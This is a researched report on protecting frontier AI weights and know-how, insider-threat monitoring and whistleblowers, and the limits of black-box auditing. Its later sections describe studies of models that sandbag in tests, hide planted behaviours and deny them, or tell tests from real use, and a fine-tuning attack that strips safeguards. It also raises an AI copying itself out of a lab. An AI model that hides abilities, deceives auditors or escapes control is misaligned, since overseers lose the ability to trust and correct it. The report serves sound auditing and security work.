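This would help with the dispute over cloud companies' staff, since a developer would no longer have to trust everyone who can log into or repair the machines. It would also make RAND's advice for SL3 easier to follow, which says that no third-party service should have access to the weights, yet lets developers keep them on a provider's dedicated cloud network. For now, Anthropic instead requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, such as access approvals and insider-threat protections.

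RAND lists confidential computing under SL4, on several conditions. The compartment must resist physical attacks and run only code that people have audited and signed in advance. This code must not be able to output the weights, and the key that protects the weights must never leave the compartment. These conditions move much of the trust from the people who operate the machines to the people who approve the code. For the same reason, RAND wants at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to override them.

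In 2024, RAND found overwhelming agreement on only two points, one of which was confidential computing, but judged that the technology wasn't ready for production use on AI chips. Some of the gaps remain. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, observed that the security guarantees of commercial products still exclude physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor as well as the AI chip. Products also lack protection against operations that are harmless individually but leak data in combination. Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to talk to chipmakers while chips are still being designed, because hardware features take years to develop.

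For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for the field. They placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights eighth. Neither was among the six priorities they rated most cost-effective, and cheaper projects such as a shared library of security guidance rated higher on that measure. Several of the study's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, though the conflicts they describe concern auditing, attack testing and the monitoring of AI agents more than hardware.

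### Limits built into hardware

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software to enforce the most important rules, since a skilled intelligence service may know of flaws that nobody else has found. It calls for keeping the weights on physically isolated machines with hardware limits on output, such as low-bandwidth cables. Every outside connection would pass through simple, special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary programs and accepts only requests to use the model or, if necessary, to train it.

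The example limit at SL4, 5% of the weights a year, is higher than the 1% at SL3, but it covers every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is 50 gigabytes a year. A token of text takes roughly four bytes, so the machines could send out about 12 billion tokens a year, or 400 a second. That would serve four customers at 100 tokens a second each, the rate RAND mentions as a possible limit for one account. A company could compress the text or run many separate machines, each with its own copy and its own allowance, but a popular chatbot would still reach the cap very quickly, so the figure can't apply unchanged to a mass-market product. RAND says that the right threshold needs more research.

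### Isolated networks and the draft SL5 standard

Under RAND's version of SL5, weights that are not in production use stay on a completely isolated network, and several people have to review and approve anything that leaves it. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any route. For a one-terabyte model, this is the same 600 gigabytes a year that the SL3 quotas would allow, so most of the protection comes from the review and from a rule that any device carrying data out must hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For models in production, RAND proposed sealed hardware modules that could run and fine-tune a model but never output its weights. It knew of no existing device of this kind.

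The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It wants leading developers to be able to put this level of security in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, published in March 2026, with help from security staff at AI companies, former government officials and data-centre operators. Most of its 43 controls are existing American government security rules with added guidance or settings for AI. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and workforce, which a company has to plan years ahead.

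The paper describes defences against attackers equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Under its design, all development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", which run only tested and signed software. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if every other defence fails undetected. The AI's own experiments run outside the enclaves, on machines that never hold the weights. At least two people must approve critical operations on the weights, including one from the group with the highest clearance.

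The bandwidth cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that people need. The draft partly addresses this through its main use case, a company close to fully automating its AI research that would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a company doesn't have to send answers to millions of customers. It can also reduce the output by deleting the model's step-by-step reasoning before a result leaves the enclave, or by sending out a short experimental plan for a weaker model to carry out. The draft leaves the size of the cap as an open question.

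Besides weights, the draft protects research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model, so a company that followed it would also restrict access to some of its scientific work. The draft also treats a misbehaving AI system as a kind of insider that might try to copy itself out. Many of the same barriers would help against that, although this version has no controls specifically for it.

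The draft is a proposal, and it leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a leading state, and whether it means much for a company's own head of security to certify its buildings.

### What the controls cost, and who wants to pay

The engineer with the faulty server would face more delay and inconvenience at higher security levels. Under the controls Anthropic has described, the engineer waits for a colleague to approve the request and logs in again from time to time. Under SL4, any change to the code that connects to the weights would wait at least 24 hours so that several people had a chance to object. Under the draft SL5 standard, the engineer would have to leave their phone outside and go through a double set of locking doors into a room with no wireless devices and, if possible,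 no windows. The enclaves forbid interactive coding, so instead of typing commands and seeing what happened, the engineer would have to write a program, have it tested and signed, and then wait for the result. At SL5, RAND would accept even a long outage rather than let someone connect an outside device to fix a critical fault.

Training could become harder too. Each enclave must be inside a single facility, and any transfer too large for its outgoing connection must go on encrypted drives. Some developers would like to spread one training run over several data centres that constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may be impossible under their rules, but speculate that some kinds of training might work with a daily exchange of drives.

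Security also requires staff and authority. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, close to the bottom of the 5–10% range it had predicted. RAND suggests a security team of at least 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger, for SL3, and about 100 people for SL4. At SL4 it would also give the team a veto over product decisions. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that security can seem to be "in tension with other company goals". It says its stricter checks on code changes haven't significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helps to review routine changes. However, these checks are relatively mild, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of them.

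The people most willing to accept the burdens of SL5 are mostly those who study foreign espionage. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, wants the United States to organise a national effort to reach it (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The task force is more cautious and asks companies to prepare for SL5 without yet committing to use it. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Slowing a laboratory's work is probably justified if a state is likely to steal a model that can automate AI research, but it is much harder to justify for a model that competitors will match within months.

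Securing weights can also reduce openness inside the company. RAND suggests that at SL4 a company should treat details of its weight security as sensitive and run some monitoring systems that most employees can't see. Anthropic still shares a good deal internally. It has removed parts of the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to avoid informing attackers, but it gives every full-time employee the full text.

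## Screening and monitoring staff, and the effect on whistleblowers

Two-party authorisation fails if the second person is careless or is helping the thief, and somebody always has the power to raise an egress limit. Developers therefore also run insider-threat programmes, which use screening, training, monitoring and investigation to identify staff who might steal or are already stealing. These programmes can also catch an employee who copies a document to show a regulator that a model is dangerous.

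### What an insider-threat programme does

Screening starts with a background check on new staff. RAND's requirements for SL3 and SL4 also include rescreening every six months for people with access to weights. Someone who was trustworthy when hired may since have run up debts, fallen out with a manager or come under pressure through relatives abroad.

Staff also need a way to report a colleague's worrying behaviour, or a stranger's offer of money, without getting into trouble. People who share an office may notice a change in someone long before software detects it.

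The stricter requirements borrow from government reliability programmes, such as the US Energy Department's programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors, doctors and security officials review each worker every year, and workers take random drug and alcohol tests. A manager with doubts about someone can take them off sensitive work at once, as a precaution. This power would suit an AI company well, because managers could act on a worry without accusing anyone. The rest is harder to copy, because federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, and an engineer who resents medical reviews can easily find another job.

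RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) gives a detailed list of monitoring measures. It extends RAND's scale from weights to know-how, with five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5) that build on SL1 to SL5. At ISL3, software learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, such as a sudden rise in the number of files opened. Security staff make random checks of desks and devices. Technicians sometimes take a computer apart to look for hidden radios or keyloggers, which record what someone types.

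At ISL4, the company combines data on building entry, travel, unusual meetings and message content to look for suspicious patterns. Staff with access to the most sensitive knowledge must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. Some must take holidays, because a scheme that needs daily attention tends to be discovered when someone else does the job for two weeks.

Decoys help too. A company can plant a tempting file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, and investigate anyone who opens it. It can also set a "canary trap" by giving each recipient a slightly different version of a document. Two possible wordings at each of n places give 2ⁿ versions, so 11 places are enough to tell 2,000 people apart. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest slightly altering training recipes or parameter settings. That seems riskier than changing the wording, because an honest colleague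 might run an expensive experiment on the altered version.

Even good monitoring mostly flags innocent people, because thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 20 honest employees, and any one flagged person has about a 4% chance of being the thief (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × 1,999)). These rates are invented, but any plausible rates would give a similar result. Some of the 20 will have been flagged because they started a new project, and one might have been flagged for collecting evidence for a complaint.

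### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

The Financial Times described OpenAI's security measures in July 2025, relying on unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the report. OpenAI had begun "information tenting", which let employees discuss a project only with colleagues who were also admitted to it, and used this system for o1, its first reasoning model. Staff needed a fingerprint scan to enter sensitive labs, internal systems could not connect to the internet without approval, and OpenAI kept part of its infrastructure offline. It had also tightened its vetting of staff.

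According to the Financial Times, OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected was distilled from its own models. Tenting makes it harder for an employee to take the methods behind a model to a competitor, but it does nothing to prevent distillation.

The measures slowed work and made it harder for teams to collaborate. One person told the newspaper that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts they needed.

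In February 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to have AI search its central development records for insider threats. The plan is a public goal that the company will grade itself on, rather than a firm commitment. An AI system could read all of the records, but Anthropic will decide what counts as suspicious. An employee who opens a colleague's safety results might be a spy, a conscientious researcher or a future whistleblower.

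Central records could also help a whistleblower if they showed what managers knew about a danger and when. Their usefulness depends on whether anyone outside management can search them and how long the company keeps them.

### The recording device in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. The company's controls on files could not have stopped it. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder two days earlier. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had repeatedly recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, nearby. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in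 that room.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before OpenAI found a recording device in a room, Alfozan allegedly asked one of the company's internal AI tools which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged, to get help building a recorder with an encrypted memory card. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it recorded Alfozan checking behind the television.

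The FBI arrested the employee on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI fired him and said it had used its own models to help trace the device to him. The company also said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the device's memory card, so it is unclear whether the device recorded any conversation.

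Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial will start on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge who sentenced Linwei Ding (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

The case for espionage has weakened since the arrest. Alfozan first stayed in jail as a flight risk, partly because he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh that prosecutors said the Saudi government had booked. On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that the defence was wrong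 to assume their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC).

Under this charge, prosecutors don't have to prove that anything said in the room was a trade secret, or that Alfozan meant to help a foreign government. Those two questions complicated Ding's case.

The case is modest evidence that monitoring is more useful for investigating a known incident than for predicting one. Staff found the device, and cameras and logs then pointed to a suspect. But the questions to OpenAI's internal tool would hardly have looked suspicious in August, because any employee planning a meeting might have asked them.

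### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

Two months before OpenAI found the recorder, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had listed hidden microphones in conference rooms among the ways to steal algorithmic insights. They describe 44 methods of attack in nine categories. RAND's 2024 study of weights had already covered 38 of these. The other six are:

- learning secrets from former employees
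- drawing secrets out of staff in apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting devices inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks what it knows

Most of the new methods capture small amounts of information, which would be nearly useless to someone trying to steal weights. At RAND's example egress limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a terabyte of weights would take centuries to copy out, but a three-kilobyte page describing a training recipe would take 27 seconds. A researcher who remembers the page can take the information without using the server.

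Insights are also worth more than their size suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, a year). A thief can use a stolen training method in every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model. Like a published architecture, though, a stolen training method is worth far more to a rival laboratory than to a criminal.

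The 20 experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They consistently ranked human intelligence, such as bribery, as the greatest threat. They were chosen mostly for their security expertise. Only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group probably knew more about attacks than about how the defences would affect research.

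RAND's main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that a single thief or compromised account exposes only part of it. The report describes a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's repository and reads the whole recipe, as any employee could |
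| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | The recipe's compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement; an authorised researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries hidden marks that identify her |
| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; an administrator passes on her request, and two people hand over the summary on a removable drive |

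RAND takes no position on which insights a company should protect. It considers ISL1 and ISL2 cheap and expects staff to notice the constraints at ISL3. It says that ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how a whole company works, and that some staff might have to live on site at ISL5. The experts disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth it, although few disputed the threat or the cost. Experts from traditional cybersecurity were more doubtful about soundproofed and shielded rooms than those with a background in intelligence.

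### What compartments do to research and safety work

From ISL2 upwards, Dr. Chen gets an answer to her question without seeing the recipe. If she had read it, she might have noticed something she didn't know to ask about, such as a step that would have made her team's work unnecessary. RAND acknowledges that researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes it particularly hard to keep each person in one compartment.

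Compartments could affect internal safety work even more. A team trying to find out why a model deceives its users may need to examine the training data, the reward system and a late change to the fine-tuning, which could be in three different compartments. If the team receives only summaries, it has to rely on the people whose work it is checking, and they may leave out the cause of the problem because they don't recognise it.

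A company could give some safety researchers access to everything. But these researchers would then be the most valuable people in the company for a spy to recruit, and ISL5 rules out such access for the most sensitive compartments. At ISL3 or ISL4, such access seems worth the risk, because the company could keep the group small and closely monitor how its members use the files without restricting which files they read.

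Compartments also make it harder to recognise a danger worth reporting. An employee may see a worrying test result without knowing whether another team has already fixed the problem, and may have nobody to ask. If they go to a regulator anyway, they will probably have weaker evidence and a greater chance of being wrong.

### When monitoring finds a whistleblower

A thief and a whistleblower can look much alike to security software, because both may open files outside their normal work, keep copies and contact people outside the company. If a regulator sends a leaked document back to the company for comment, the hidden marks in it will identify the source just as they would a spy.

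Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2, in the form of a policy that lets staff report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This is sensible, but an employee who thinks the company is about to release a dangerous model needs a channel that also covers concerns beyond security.

The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner shows how hard it can be to separate a leak investigation from retaliation. After the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum, he sent the board a memo saying the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers for feedback, and that managers had told him the memo was also a factor. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders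 can't tell who is right, because the evidence is inside the company. Many employees have probably broken a confidentiality rule, so a company that wants to dismiss a critic can often find a legitimate reason.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns and refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

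Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises and would remove them from its standard exit papers.

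These agreements had little to do with protecting trade secrets. Trade secret law gives a company good reason to make staff sign confidentiality agreements, but a former employee can call a safety team underfunded without revealing any technique. A ban on criticism protects the company's reputation, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreements would have remained in force without it.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and it told the people bound by them that they were free to disclose that they had signed and to raise safety concerns.

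In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff raise concerns openly as long as they protected trade secrets.

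The letter's most controversial request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would let individuals decide when to release information that could be dangerous. He also thought that colleagues would stop trusting safety staff with secrets. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee.

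Achiam's objection is strong for information such as a training recipe. A whistleblower who published one to prove that a model was unsafe could do lasting damage, because nobody could take it back. The objection is much weaker for a test result, or a memo in which a manager overrules the safety team. The signatories' request also made more sense when employees had no responsible official to tell about such risks, which has since partly changed.

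In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's earlier agreements had required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive government whistleblower payments. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

### What the law protects

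Three legal texts matter most for someone who wants to report a danger at an American AI company, and one of them is still a bill.

| | Who may report | To whom | About what | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1833(b) of Title 18, in force since 2016 | Any individual | US officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | A suspected violation of law | Immunity under trade secret law |
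| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues able to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | No retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress or managers | Violations of law, serious dangers, and security lapses that could let foreigners acquire AI technology | No retaliation |

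Section 1833(b) of the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity from federal and state trade secret liability when they give secret test results to a federal official solely to report a suspected crime. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they can't claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee they later sue.

The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, independent scientists or foreign regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office. It doesn't stop a company from firing the whistleblower, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence. It is also limited to a "violation of law", which excludes the lawful dangers that the letter's signatories had in mind.

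Employees may also have to prove that they qualify for the immunity. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the case because it did not yet have evidence of what he had taken and why, and it ordered him to return the documents. An employee may therefore win because of the immunity but still bear the cost of fighting the lawsuit.

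SB 53 partly fills the gap in protection for staff who report dangers that are lawful. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it bars them from punishing covered staff for such reports and from using contracts to prevent them. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

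SB 53's main weakness is that it covers few people. A safety researcher who assesses catastrophic risks qualifies, but an engineer on another team who sees the same evidence may not. Contractors, whom security teams treat as insiders, also appear not to be covered. Other staff can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 protects an employee from being dismissed for telling the attorney general about a lawful but catastrophic danger, but that employee may not qualify for immunity under section 1833(b) if the report contains trade secrets.

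The federal bill would cover far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support, and House members introduced a companion bill. It would let a worker who suffers retaliation complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and it would bar employers from making staff sign these rights away. It would protect someone in Aschenbrenner's position, because a warning that foreign spies could steal a company's technology would count as a protected report. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since.

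### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and says that staff remain free to go to government agencies. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

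These promises are better than the 2024 exit papers, but they don't cover monitoring well enough. A hotline is anonymous only if the company can't work out who used it, and an employee who files a report from a work laptop may leave traces in the logs that the security team searches for signs of theft. An outside firm could run the hotline, and staff could reach it from their own phones. Developers could also apply two-party authorisation to the security team, so that nobody could search a named employee's records without a written reason and approval from someone outside the team. Investigators could still pursue a suspected thief, but a manager trying to identify who had called the regulator would have to request the search in writing.

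## What outside researchers cannot study without the weights

Most outside researchers can study a closed model only as a paying customer would, by sending it text and reading its answers, while an employee who worries about the model can often open a colleague's test results. This black-box access is enough for some studies and useless for others, and people who argue about secrecy often don't say which kind they mean.

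### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors more than black-box access. At the time, governments were planning rules that relied on outside audits, while companies' voluntary arrangements gave auditors little beyond black-box access.

A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them and, without white-box access, has to guess which ones. With white-box access, the auditor can use gradients, which developers also use in training, to find small changes to a prompt that would make a harmful answer more likely. The auditor can also alter the model's internal numbers directly to look for failures that nobody has found a prompt for, or fine-tune the model to check whether it still has an ability that its developer tried to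 train away.

Casper and colleagues describe two other kinds of access. Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, none of which are in the weights file.

"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that an audit needs deeper access to provide more assurance. The paper suggested that auditors could work on a developer's own servers or premises, and it did not call for developers to publish weights.

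The paper surveys techniques and explains well why internal access ought to help, but it doesn't compare auditors with and without that access on the same models. Several teams have since made such comparisons, and their results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

### Testing behaviour

Outside researchers can prove that a model does something by querying it. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of film stills, sometimes from prompts that named no film. Anyone with an account could check this by trying the same prompts.

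Proving through queries that a model doesn't do something is much harder than proving that it does. If n randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that rate would still pass all n prompts about 5% of the time, or (1 − 3/n)ⁿ. After a million clean prompts, the rate could be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a service that answers a billion prompts daily.

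Even that limit holds only if the test prompts resemble real ones and the model responds to both in the same way. The second condition is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

### Measuring what fine-tuning does

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it, so a developer deciding whether to publish them needs to know how easily retraining would remove the model's safeguards. Outside researchers can't find this out by querying the original model.

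Outside researchers can study some effects of fine-tuning without the weights if the developer offers a fine-tuning service. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to strip GPT-3.5 Turbo of its safeguards without seeing its weights, using ten harmful examples and spending less than 20 cents. They found the same weakness in Meta's Llama 2, whose weights they had.

Researchers can use a developer's fine-tuning service to test whether fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, but only on the models the developer offers for fine-tuning and with the examples and training methods it allows. They also can't inspect which weights changed, so they may learn that the safeguards failed but not why.

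### Reading a model's activations

Activations are the numbers each layer computes while the model processes an input. Researchers often study them with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is true.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects a model of telling conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for a pattern in its answers. Access to activations also lets the auditor test whether the model represents the user's politics internally. If no probe can find such a representation, the model is much less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

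*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares two detectors on a similar problem. The experiment prompted Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. One detector used only the model's output probabilities, and the other used its activations. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. As the model gave its wrong answers more confidently, the output detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the activation detector's stayed near 0.95. The experiment tested only one kind of deception in one model, but it covers the case that should worry an auditor most, in which a false answer looks just like a true one.

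Internal access doesn't always help. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared methods for detecting false statements about images. For errors caused by the model's language habits, every internal method beat the black-box ones, by 0.12 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. For errors that depended on the image, the black-box methods matched the best internal method and beat some of the others.

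The "black-box" detectors in both studies used the model's output probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would count as grey-box access. A customer who sees only the text would probably do worse.

Developers' own scientists face this conflict too. RAND concedes that popular interpretability software breaks its SL3 rules, and warns that an engineer who can run the model with any loss function they choose and see the result can easily extract the weights. A company that tightens its security could therefore have fewer people able to explain its own model's behaviour, and outsiders would be unable to do that work instead.

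### Looking for hidden behaviour

Auditors most want to find behaviours that appear only in some situations and that a model's answers deny. Most of the direct comparisons between levels of access concern this task.

Black-box methods have done surprisingly well. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three sets of models to use a piece of secret knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. In all three settings, the most effective methods were based on writing the opening words of a reply to invite the secret, then letting the model continue. Methods that read the model's internals also helped, but less.

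In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained each version of the model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. They used two methods to teach the behaviour and two to discourage confession, which gave 56 versions (14 × 2 × 2). An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it named ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if one of them was right.

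| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Prompts from a helper model that make the target write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's replies, written by a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

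Some internal tools were more useful than the one in the table. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with one of the internal tools, and 15 with either of two black-box tools.

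This is good evidence that auditors can do a lot without the weights, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer can do. The best black-box tools let the agent write part of the model's reply or drop the chat format, which public services for closed models often don't allow. Some of the failures were also the agent's fault. When one internal tool pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles, though a more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

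The hardest versions had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on these versions.

Being able to retrain the model made more difference in a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests (sandbagging), and a second team had to identify them. The second team had the weights throughout, but the first-round rules barred it from training the models. In that round it spent 160 person-hours, relied mainly on prompts and transcripts, and judged one of the five models correctly. The only model it was confident was fit to release was one of the two sandbagging models.

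In the second round, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It judged two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin.

That score understates how well the method works. A single worked example of a test question restored both sandbagging models to full ability, but the team had no time to try it on the task where one of them was holding back. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Results from one team and a handful of models are far too little evidence to estimate how often any of this would work.

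Two newer methods also need more than queries. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so prompts near the hidden trigger produce a large difference between the two models. The auditor needs the suspect model's activations but doesn't have to know the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a limited part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples can also expose a hidden behaviour without the trigger. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet properly compared it with other ways of auditing.

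These results may mean that clever prompting works as long as some prompt makes the model reveal the behaviour, and that deeper access becomes useful when no prompt does. But internal tools also failed on *AuditBench*'s hardest models, so deeper access does not always help. Researchers planted all the behaviours in these two contests, and nobody knows how closely they resemble a fault that arises by accident while a company trains a frontier model.

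### Tracing an ability to its training data

Queries can sometimes prove that a particular text was in a model's training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and got it to repeat more than 10,000 memorised passages, which they confirmed by matching them to a large collection of web text. But if a model doesn't repeat a text, that is very weak evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

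To identify the sources a model was trained on, researchers need the data itself, because nobody can read a list of sources off the weights. Casper and colleagues cite David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, who found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel could do this because the dataset was public.

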